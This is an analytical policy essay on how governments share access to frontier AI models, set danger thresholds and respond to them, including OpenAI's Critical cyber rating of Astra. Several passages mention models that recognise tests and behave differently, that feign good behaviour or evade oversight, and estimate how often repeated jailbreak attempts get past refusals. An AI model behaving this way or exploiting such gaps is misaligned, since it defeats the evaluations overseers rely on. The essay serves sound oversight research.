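Anthropic chose to give Britain's AISI the model that month. British officials also negotiated directly with the company to get supervised access for British firms, especially in finance. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) presented Britain as the only country outside the United States to secure such arrangements through its own institute.

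The US government soon began to take over these decisions. In May, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access, saying the company lacked the computing power to serve them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to the next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After the block ended, Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide. But it coordinated with the government before offering Mythos to more international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

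In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same report, a White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases. Both statements can be true, because a government with no formal power of approval can still make requests that companies are reluctant to refuse.

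This affected Britain in September, when Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its tests before release. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quoted a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies." The official added that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

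On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says the change allows American developers to share models with AISI before release.

### How access has spread

Early access has so far spread through private arrangements between American companies and the two governments they trust most, and the White House can interrupt these arrangements. Anthropic decided that Britain would get Mythos Preview. The White House asked for the later models to be kept back, then changed its mind. The Network had no part in these decisions.

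The September episode is the closest thing yet to a test of the argument. Britain lost access it valued, and its institute could not examine one of the most dangerous models before release. If joint testing pushes governments toward wider agreements, we would expect Britain to have sought a guarantee against losing access again. It may have done so in private. But the only reported outcome was that companies could again choose to share their models, which left Britain about where it had been in the spring. Washington removed the immediate problem in a few weeks and, as far as is known, accepted no lasting obligation.

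Some critics think Britain should not depend on goodwill. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who wrote that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The same article also offers a less worrying interpretation. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so the skipped tests might have been a single decision rather than a policy. The White House's request later showed that there was a policy, though it was short-lived.

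Britain could gain access without an international agreement by making testing mandatory, so that no company could sell a model in Britain until AISI had tested it. But a company might then release the model everywhere except Britain. A large market such as the EU has more leverage, which is one reason a common rule among several governments would be useful, though each government could start requiring tests without one.

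Joint testing therefore benefits from an agreement on early access but doesn't require one. Governments can compare methods using public models. To assess a new model, they can make a deal with its developer, pass a law or read another institute's report. These alternatives work best among allies. Although the United States and China have exchanged views on testing before release, the American and British institutes examined China's Kimi K3 only after it was public. An agreement would add most between rivals, because their companies have no reason to volunteer models to the other side's government. But the Network's exercises create no pressure for such an agreement, because China is not a member.

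### From access to evidence

Testers who get a model early may still learn little from it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this objection in September, after leading companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, explained the next day that this is partly because companies don't usually make precise safety claims that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that when a model does well on a company's safety tests, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to pass them.

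This objection is strongest for loss of control. A tester with an early version of a model without safeguards can learn a great deal about its ability to carry out cyberattacks in a few days, because the model either breaks into the practice network or it doesn't. The same access may prove almost nothing about what the model would do when nobody is watching.

The hope of future access can also influence what testers report. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that evaluators who fear a company won't invite them back have a reason to be generous in their findings. He was criticising a standard for private evaluators, but a government institute that depends on voluntary access has the same incentive. AISI has published unwelcome results, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's models, but a company that took offence could legally refuse it access to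 the next model.

Outside testers have usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. Testers who saw only the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. They also learn little about the company's monitoring or how its staff respond to warning signs. Apollo sells evaluations and wants to do this deeper work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But it is hard to dispute that testing just before release is too late if a model can do harm during training.

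The proposed remedy is to embed evaluators, which means letting outsiders work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories called on every leading AI company to take in several evaluation organisations with different expertise. They said the evaluators should be independent and free to publish, apart from temporary redactions for reasons such as security and privacy, and that companies should not be able to punish them for unflattering findings. They also said evaluators should have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including to its systems, data and offices.

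The signatories addressed companies, not governments. Leaders of the largest developers had already endorsed the idea that month. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Under a timetable the White House announced in December, those companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

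OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo, one of the four, had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

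If embedded evaluators get the access they want, they will see more than any government institute has seen in the Network's exercises, without an agreement between states. A government that can read their reports has less need to negotiate its own early access, but this depends on what the companies let the evaluators publish. If a company removed parts of a report, a government outside the United States could not check them and would again have to ask the developer or the US government for the model.

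## From shared tests to shared danger thresholds

If joint testing leads towards limits, we would expect governments that compare scores to agree next on which scores count as dangerous. So far they have hardly begun to do so, though they agree on a good deal about how to test models.

### The parts of a threshold

Before a score can serve as a threshold, governments have to agree on which ability the test measures, how hard testers should try to elicit it, what baseline to compare the model with, where to set the cut-off, and how far below it a warning should come.

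Officials who fear biological weapons could test whether a model answers questions about viruses, whether it finds mistakes in a laboratory procedure, or whether beginners get further in a laboratory with its help than with an internet search. The last test comes closest to measuring the danger but takes the most time and money. Which test best predicts harm is a technical question, although experts have few real attacks to learn from. Officials must also judge which harms deserve a threshold at all.

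The way testers count successes also matters, as the Network's members note in guidance completed in July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It passes if one success is enough, but scores 10% if testers average the attempts. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so counting one success as a pass suits a threshold meant for that attacker.

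Testers should try about as hard to elicit an ability from a model as the attackers they are planning for would. For open-weight models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend measuring what a well-resourced group could make the model do with further training. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. Doing the training well takes technical skill, but deciding whether to plan for a lone amateur or a foreign intelligence agency is a matter of judgement.

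Officials can make that judgement precise when they want to. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies should protect their models against outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives models' scores meaning by using people with different levels of experience as baselines. In 2023, models could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years. They also outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, so a government that had set its threshold at PhD level would consider it crossed. A different study would be needed if the threshold were beginners succeeding in a real laboratory with a model's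 help. Testers can use either baseline, but the choice depends on which people the government is worried about.

Governments cannot set a danger threshold from test results alone. Even if experts knew how much each extra point on a test added to the chance of an attack, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits, such as in medicine, and they might reasonably disagree. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold depends partly on how well a society can withstand and recover from harm, so the same ability could be tolerable in one country but not in another.

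The warning should come before the cut-off, because tests can miss part of a model's ability and the model may improve after testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one developer's "alert threshold", meant to give early warning of dangerous abilities. The likely size of a test's error is a technical question, but how much caution to add depends on whether a government would rather respond to a false alarm or miss a real danger.

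Institutes that follow Adan and colleagues' advice to leave acceptable risk aside can agree on almost everything a threshold needs except the number.

### Two scores and one line

Suppose two governments set a cut-off of 50% on a test of 100 hacking tasks. One government's institute tests a model and measures 46%. The other's works harder to draw out the same model's abilities and measures 56%. The standard error, which describes how much a score would vary by chance between similar sets of tasks, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so the first institute's interval is 36% to 56% and the second's is 46% to 66%. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result reliably shows whether the model has reached the cut-off.

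With 400 tasks, the standard error would halve to 2.5 points. If the scores stayed the same, the intervals would run from about 41% to 51% and from about 51% to 61%. The first institute would be fairly confident that the model was below the threshold, and the second would be confident that it was above. More tasks reduce the error due to chance but not the 10-point difference due to elicitation. If the threshold concerns what a skilled attacker could do, the higher score is usually better evidence, because the model did complete those tasks.

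In practice, a score based on 100 tasks would be less precise than this. The Network's guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, that testers use 70–80% of the tasks to refine their methods and keep 20–30% for the score they report. Otherwise they may tune their methods to the same tasks that determine the score. With 25 tasks left for the score, the standard error would be about 10 points. The testers would need about 400 tasks in total to bring it back to 5.

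A safety margin could make the disagreement matter less. If the governments set an alert at 40%, both institutes would report that the model had passed it. A model with a true score of 50% would score below 40% by chance only about 2% of the time. But if weak elicitation lowered its expected score by 10 points, it would score below the alert about half the time, so a margin that allows only for chance is too narrow. A margin would also cause false alarms, because a model with a true score of 45%, which is below the cut-off, would set off the alert about five times in six.

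Any threshold is less reliable if models can recognise tests, because a model that behaves differently during testing may score below a threshold it could exceed.

### The plan that ministers made in Seoul

Governments came closest to promising a shared threshold at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They gave two examples of models that could pose such risks, one that can meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

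The UK government said this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France, and gave no institution the job of writing them. Ahead of that summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, urged the participating countries to commit to developing and implementing standard thresholds. It thought the AI safety institutes and the developers could do the technical work together.

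France instead turned the Paris summit of February 2025 towards innovation and investment. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* concluded that the organisers had ignored the promises made in Seoul. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described how participants had to hold their sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Both accounts are by critics, but no shared threshold followed the summit. Tse and colleagues recount that in 2026 a United Nations scientific panel still called shared, standardised thresholds an urgent need.

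The order of events weakens the argument that testing leads to thresholds. Ministers announced their plan six months before the Network existed, so its joint tests cannot have led to it. They then let the plan lapse in the same year that the Network ran its second and third exercises. The failure in Paris did not stop the institutes from testing models together, which suggests that they did not need common thresholds to do so.

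### What the Network's members agreed in 2026

The Network's members have since published two agreed accounts of good testing, and neither mentions danger thresholds. The first, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, came out in February 2026, after the members met in San Diego the previous December. It lists eight areas of agreement. The members agree, among other things, that evaluators should set clear objectives before they begin, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty, and make their main findings understandable to policymakers. The members did not discuss which findings should prompt policymakers to act.

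Members and industry representatives discussed whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the thing they measure could lead to real-world harm. Some participants objected that evaluators don't always set out to measure risk, and the question stayed open. Without a risk model, governments could not easily justify a danger threshold, because they would have no reason to choose 50% over 30%.

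The July guidance is more detailed. It covers tests that a computer can grade automatically, and it is meant for outside evaluators who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI. Parts of it would help anyone setting a threshold. For example, it recommends comparing models with people or other AI systems where that suits the purpose, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes studies of human uplift, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. These studies bear most directly on the danger that ministers described in Seoul.

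In a paper published around the same time, France's institute came closer to the idea of a threshold. According to AISI, the institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision their results would inform and which results would change the next step. Following this advice would give an institute something like a threshold, but each institute would choose its own.

The members have therefore had good opportunities to report that the lack of common thresholds was hurting their work. Instead they listed problems such as how to set priorities, how much to disclose and how to test whole AI systems rather than models. They may have avoided thresholds for political reasons. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will keep advocating for American interests in the Network, and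 describes its aims there as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Whatever the reason, the institutes kept comparing their methods without common thresholds.

### Who draws the lines now

The European Union's code of practice leaves companies to set their own thresholds, even though the EU has legal powers over developers. A company that signs the code must define levels of risk for each major danger, based on what its models can do. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must add a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail. It can go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

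CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must fix their criteria in advance. This prevents them from loosening the criteria just before a release, but two companies could still reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models. The code mentions the Network as a possible source of information about risks, if the EU AI Office endorses it for that purpose, but gives the Network no role in setting the levels.

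Chinese organisations have gone further in defining danger thresholds, though most of this work comes from laboratories and expert bodies. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use "red lines" for outcomes that nobody should accept and "yellow lines" for early warnings. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory tested leading models in seven areas of risk. None crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. By August 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, several models had crossed a key threshold that the organisation had set for its own risk monitor without an agreement between governments.

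Tse and colleagues adapt these lines to open-weight models, and argue that each line should be set at a lower level of capability for them than for models that stay on a company's servers. They reason that a developer can't watch how people use a downloaded copy, and that anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on to people who lack that skill. Their call for stricter treatment of open models is notable because one of the two organisations behind it sells AI and publishes its models openly.

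China's main AI standards body, TC260, has its own framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, and a third version followed in September 2026. A foreign government trying to agree a threshold with China would have several frameworks to read but, as Asia Society notes, no evaluator with clear authority.

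GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) claims there is more agreement than this, with the major powers converging on the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It also finds that laws and proposals in several countries, including China, South Korea and the United States, tend to set the threshold for the most powerful models at around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training calculations.

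Such a number would be easy to share, but computing power is only a proxy for capability, so it identifies which models deserve close attention rather than which are dangerous. The proposed range is also wide, with an upper end ten times its lower end.

### One danger in three definitions

Governments and companies agree less when they describe the same danger in detail. The ministers in Seoul were concerned about AI helping non-state actors. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set out a threshold for biological weapons that its members could support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a stricter test from Meta, under which a model is a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario.

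| Definition | What the model must do to cross the line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Seoul Summit | Meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons | None given |
| Frontier Model Forum | Meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that low-skill attackers need to create biological threats | What they traditionally needed |
| Meta's critical threshold | Uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario | Help available from other sources |

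A model that cut the time a beginner needs to make a dangerous virus from a year to three months would cross the companies' common line even if a free rival model did the same, because beginners traditionally needed the full year. It would not cross Meta's line in that case, because its help would not be unique. A model that was useless to beginners but saved a trained microbiologist months of work would not cross the companies' common line, which covers only low-skill attackers. It might well cross the line from Seoul if that microbiologist belonged to a terrorist group.

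The word "meaningfully" also hides a disagreement about numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that the similar phrase "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace the qualitative thresholds in its safety framework with quantitative ones, even though it considers the framework comparatively detailed. The vagueness probably helped the ministers in Seoul reach agreement, since 27 countries could accept the wording without deciding how much help is too much.

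Campaigners for red lines have faced the same choice between wide support and precision. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also proposed red lines on weapons, cyberattacks, deception and seeking power. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes the call's worldwide support and its demand for clear and verifiable thresholds. As of early December 2026, governments had not announced such an agreement.

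These proposals show that Chinese and Western experts can name the same dangers, but none of the signatories could commit a government. A red line against self-copying also still needs a test. Someone would have to decide whether a model crosses it by copying itself inside a practice network with no defences, or only by doing so on a well-guarded commercial server.

### Agreeing on the danger before testing for it

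The United States and China might have to agree on what is dangerous before they can test AI jointly. In September 2026, China's state broadcaster published a post that observers took as a signal of Beijing's conditions for coming talks with Washington. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the post called for separating "a genuine security threat" from mere competition in technology. China had also raised the idea of joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

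The American think tank recommended that the two governments try to define such a threat, starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. This puts the definition before joint testing, whereas the argument about testing puts it after. Allies can test first and decide later what the results mean, because neither suspects the other of using the tests to hold it back. A rival that does suspect this will want to know which capabilities are at issue before it lets anyone examine them. A shared threshold could then be a condition of joint testing, which would make both the threshold and the testing harder to achieve.

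### Sharing a test without sharing a line

Governments often measure something the same way but set different limits on it. Police in many countries measure the alcohol in a driver's blood in the same units, but the legal limit is 0.02% in Sweden and 0.08% in most American states. Swedish and American scientists can compare their instruments without agreeing on which limit is right.

AI institutes could do the same by publishing a model's score together with the elicitation, the baseline and the uncertainty, and letting each government apply its own cut-off. The institutes would need to agree on the technical parts of a threshold so that everyone knew what the score meant, but they could leave the judgements to their governments. The Network has adopted roughly this division of labour, and it seems to work well enough for the people doing the tests.

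Different alcohol limits for drivers cause little trouble because a driver in Texas doesn't endanger anyone in Stockholm, but an open-weight model released in one country is available in all of them. If three countries use the same test but set their limits at 40%, 50% and 60%, a developer in the third can publish a model that scores 55% and stay within its own country's limit. People in the other two countries can then download a model that their governments consider too dangerous. The effective limit for open-weight models is therefore the one set by the most permissive country with a capable developer.

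National limits work better for hosted models, because a company can refuse to serve customers in a particular country. But that only blocks users in that country. If a government bars a model with strong hacking skills, someone with legal access to the model abroad could still use it to attack that country's hospitals.

The United States already treats equally capable models differently. The Center for American Progress points out that the government has restricted releases by American companies but exempts Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary framework. Officials could therefore delay an American company's model while people in the United States download a comparable Chinese one.

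A release in one country can also loosen the rules in another. Under the EU's code of practice, a company is exempt from the commitment to secure a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The exemption is sensible, since a thief has little reason to steal the weaker model, but it lets a Chinese or American developer reduce the commitments of companies in Europe by releasing a stronger model for download. Tse and colleagues likewise consider the added risk of an open model small if the model only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even when each looks acceptable by itself.

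Joint testing does not require a shared threshold, but governments would find one useful if they wanted to control open-weight models. A country with a strict threshold has a strong reason to want a common one, because it can't enforce its own. A more permissive country has less reason to agree, because its threshold already works as its government intends and its developers would lose sales and influence if it were lowered. More accurate joint tests would give the strict country a better idea of what it is exposed to, but they would persuade the permissive government only if its own officials came to fear the same harm.

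## From a crossed threshold to an agreed response

According to the argument that joint testing leads to limits, governments that share a danger threshold must next agree what to do when a model crosses it. Crossing a threshold must lead to some response almost by definition, since nobody would set a threshold if crossing it changed nothing. But the response doesn't have to be a limit on the model. A government can also respond by warning people who might come under attack, without needing another government's agreement.

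### Thresholds that only warn

Flood agencies set warning levels for rivers, although they can't stop the rain. When a river passes its level, residents move their cars to higher ground. A threshold for AI can be just as useful if the people who hear the warning know how to protect themselves.

Britain used the Zero Energy results in this way. When AISI published them, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The centre warned that progress in AI had changed the risks for all these organisations and, as Constantin reported, told them to reassess their resilience now.

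Companies can also use thresholds to direct defensive work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches High for cyberattacks, OpenAI is supposed to help improve society's cyberdefences as well as protect the model. When one reaches Critical for biology, the company is supposed to contribute to pandemic preparedness.

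Such warnings help only if defenders can act in time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from a previous range of six to ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. If the gap stayed the same, people could download a model with similar hacking ability between early January and early April 2027, and organisations would have until then to repair their systems.

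Warnings help less against biological weapons, because a health service can't vaccinate people against a virus that nobody has made yet. The case for a limit is strongest where defence is slow or impossible, while a threshold that only warns defenders may be enough where they can keep up.

### What each response costs

The least demanding response is to tell a government or the public about the dangerous model. This does the developer little harm, although it may attract unwelcome attention. Further testing is more expensive, especially if it involves studies in a biology laboratory, and the developer may have to hold the model back until the testing is done.

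Safeguards use computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's most capable models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Safeguards also sometimes block customers' harmless requests, and OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity.

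A developer loses sales when it restricts a release, but it can reduce the loss by giving different customers different versions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak, a programme that OpenAI expanded three days after its first warning about Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5% of requests for advanced cyber work. A version without the outer layer of cyber guardrails answered only 2%, presumably because the model itself had been trained to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model for the most trusted users, answered 95%.

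A limit on internal use slows the company's own research and engineering. Stopping training delays the next model and perhaps the ones after it, so it is usually the most expensive response. But the length of a restriction can matter more than its type. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model earns $5 million a day. If a two-week pause in training delays the next model by two weeks, the company loses about $70 million. If it keeps a finished model off the market for six months, it loses about $900 million.

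A warning shifts work to the hospitals, banks and software companies that have to defend themselves, while a halt in training burdens the developer and its investors. A government without a leading developer therefore has more reason to favour a halt than one whose companies would have to stop training.

### If-then commitments and the promise made in Seoul

An if-then commitment sets the response before anyone knows when it will be needed. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) and gave its basic form in a second Carnegie paper that December: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays the model until the mitigations are in place. For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, it won't release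 the model publicly until it can reliably block such requests.

Karnofsky mainly argues that people can agree on such a promise without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. Someone who thinks a capability is decades away gives up almost nothing by promising to respond to it, and someone who expects it next year gets a plan. This makes if-then commitments easier to negotiate than an immediate pause, which would require sceptics to make sacrifices because of a danger they don't believe in.

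The same feature makes the commitments fragile. Some people make the promise because they expect never to have to keep it, and when the capability arrives they discover what they must give up to keep it. By then they also have a valuable model that they didn't have when they promised.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that something like this has already happened. It imagines the triggers a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people or feign good behaviour. Models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and the post concludes that companies should pause until they know which safeguards are appropriate. Companies never made these commitments, so they haven't broken them, and the triggers are vague enough that a developer could dispute most of them. But the exercise does suggest that people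 can get used to behaviour they once found alarming after seeing it many times.

Companies made a promise of this kind on May 21, 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published it as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) that lists the 16 original signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.AI, also signed, although China did not join the plan for shared thresholds that ministers announced at the same summit.

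According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. Each company would release the details before the next summit, in France. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

The promise covers development, so it is a capability limit and is stricter than a ban on release. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes the promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", but only "in the most extreme circumstances". Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards. It can keep the promise by stopping, by improving its safeguards, or by concluding that its existing ones are good enough.

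This promise, like the ministers' plan for shared thresholds, came before the Network and the first published joint tests, so joint testing cannot have caused it. Karnofsky says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly detailed frameworks. The pressure to name a response came from public concern, researchers and two governments hosting a summit.

### How OpenAI rewrote its commitments

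OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 and issued the current version in April 2025. It covers capabilities that could lead to the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High level must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

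For biology, a model counts as High if it can meaningfully help a beginner create a known threat. It counts as Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a person once connected to laboratory equipment. For AI research, one sign of the Critical level is that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months.

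The 2025 text removed the Critical level for persuasion, which the original framework had applied to models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its usage policies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, because the need for a response from society doesn't excuse the company from making one. If a model reached the old Critical level for persuasion today, the framework wouldn't require any response.

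OpenAI also states in the list of changes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. This is true of many risks because a developer can refuse dangerous requests and guard the weights. It also means that OpenAI normally responds to a more dangerous model by protecting it better and carrying on.

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could go down to 80% but not to 50%.

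But if the rival's model is open-weight and people can remove its safeguards, almost any protection is better than the rival's. The main restraint would then be the requirement not to raise the overall risk, which is weak because attackers could already use the rival's model. The clause does not cancel the duty to protect a Critical model during development, but it could lower the standard that the protections have to meet.

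When OpenAI published the new text, it had not decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside critic, highlighted this gap. OpenAI's temporary answer was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

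### The first models rated Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Under the framework, OpenAI must start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before making a formal decision. Over the next four weeks, OpenAI used every type of response, from a notice to a halt.

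| Response | What OpenAI did in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notify | Told the public that Astra might be Critical |
| Test further | Ran more benchmarks and expert assessments, and rated Astra Critical on September 1 |
| Add safeguards | Isolated its research systems, monitored Astra whenever it used tools, and trained it to refuse more requests |
| Restrict release | Delayed parts of the release, then kept the most advanced cyber functions for selected testers |
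| Restrict internal use | Paused work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements |
| Stop training | Paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger run until August 28 |

The new rating does not explain all of these measures. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident, though in its August 18 post OpenAI also cited Astra's possible rating as a reason for slowing down. A company that crossed the threshold without an embarrassing break-in might have paused less.

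OpenAI's evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. The company worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on that version, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the host computer. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

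Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is less clear-cut. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra succeeded in all the simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. But the two were almost level at evading detection, at 52% and 51%, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The Critical definition does not specify how hardened a "hardened" target must be, so a company that wanted a lower rating could have cited these results, but OpenAI chose the stricter interpretation.

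Whether OpenAI then followed its own rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If the duty to halt began on August 7, OpenAI did not fully comply, because it continued smaller training runs and some work on Astra. If the duty began with the formal rating on September 1, OpenAI could argue that it had already defined the necessary safeguards and so had nothing left to halt. It had restarted the large training run four days before that rating. OpenAI sets both the date of the rating and the standard for the safeguards, which makes its framework hard to violate.

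OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was still rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra against the 2025 thresholds and mentioned no new version. In its announcement, OpenAI explained what the safeguards have to prevent but not what score they have to reach.

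The safeguards did improve. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) that at least one of ten attempts got past the model's refusals. In practice the attempts are not independent, and the attacker also has to get past separate filters and account monitoring.

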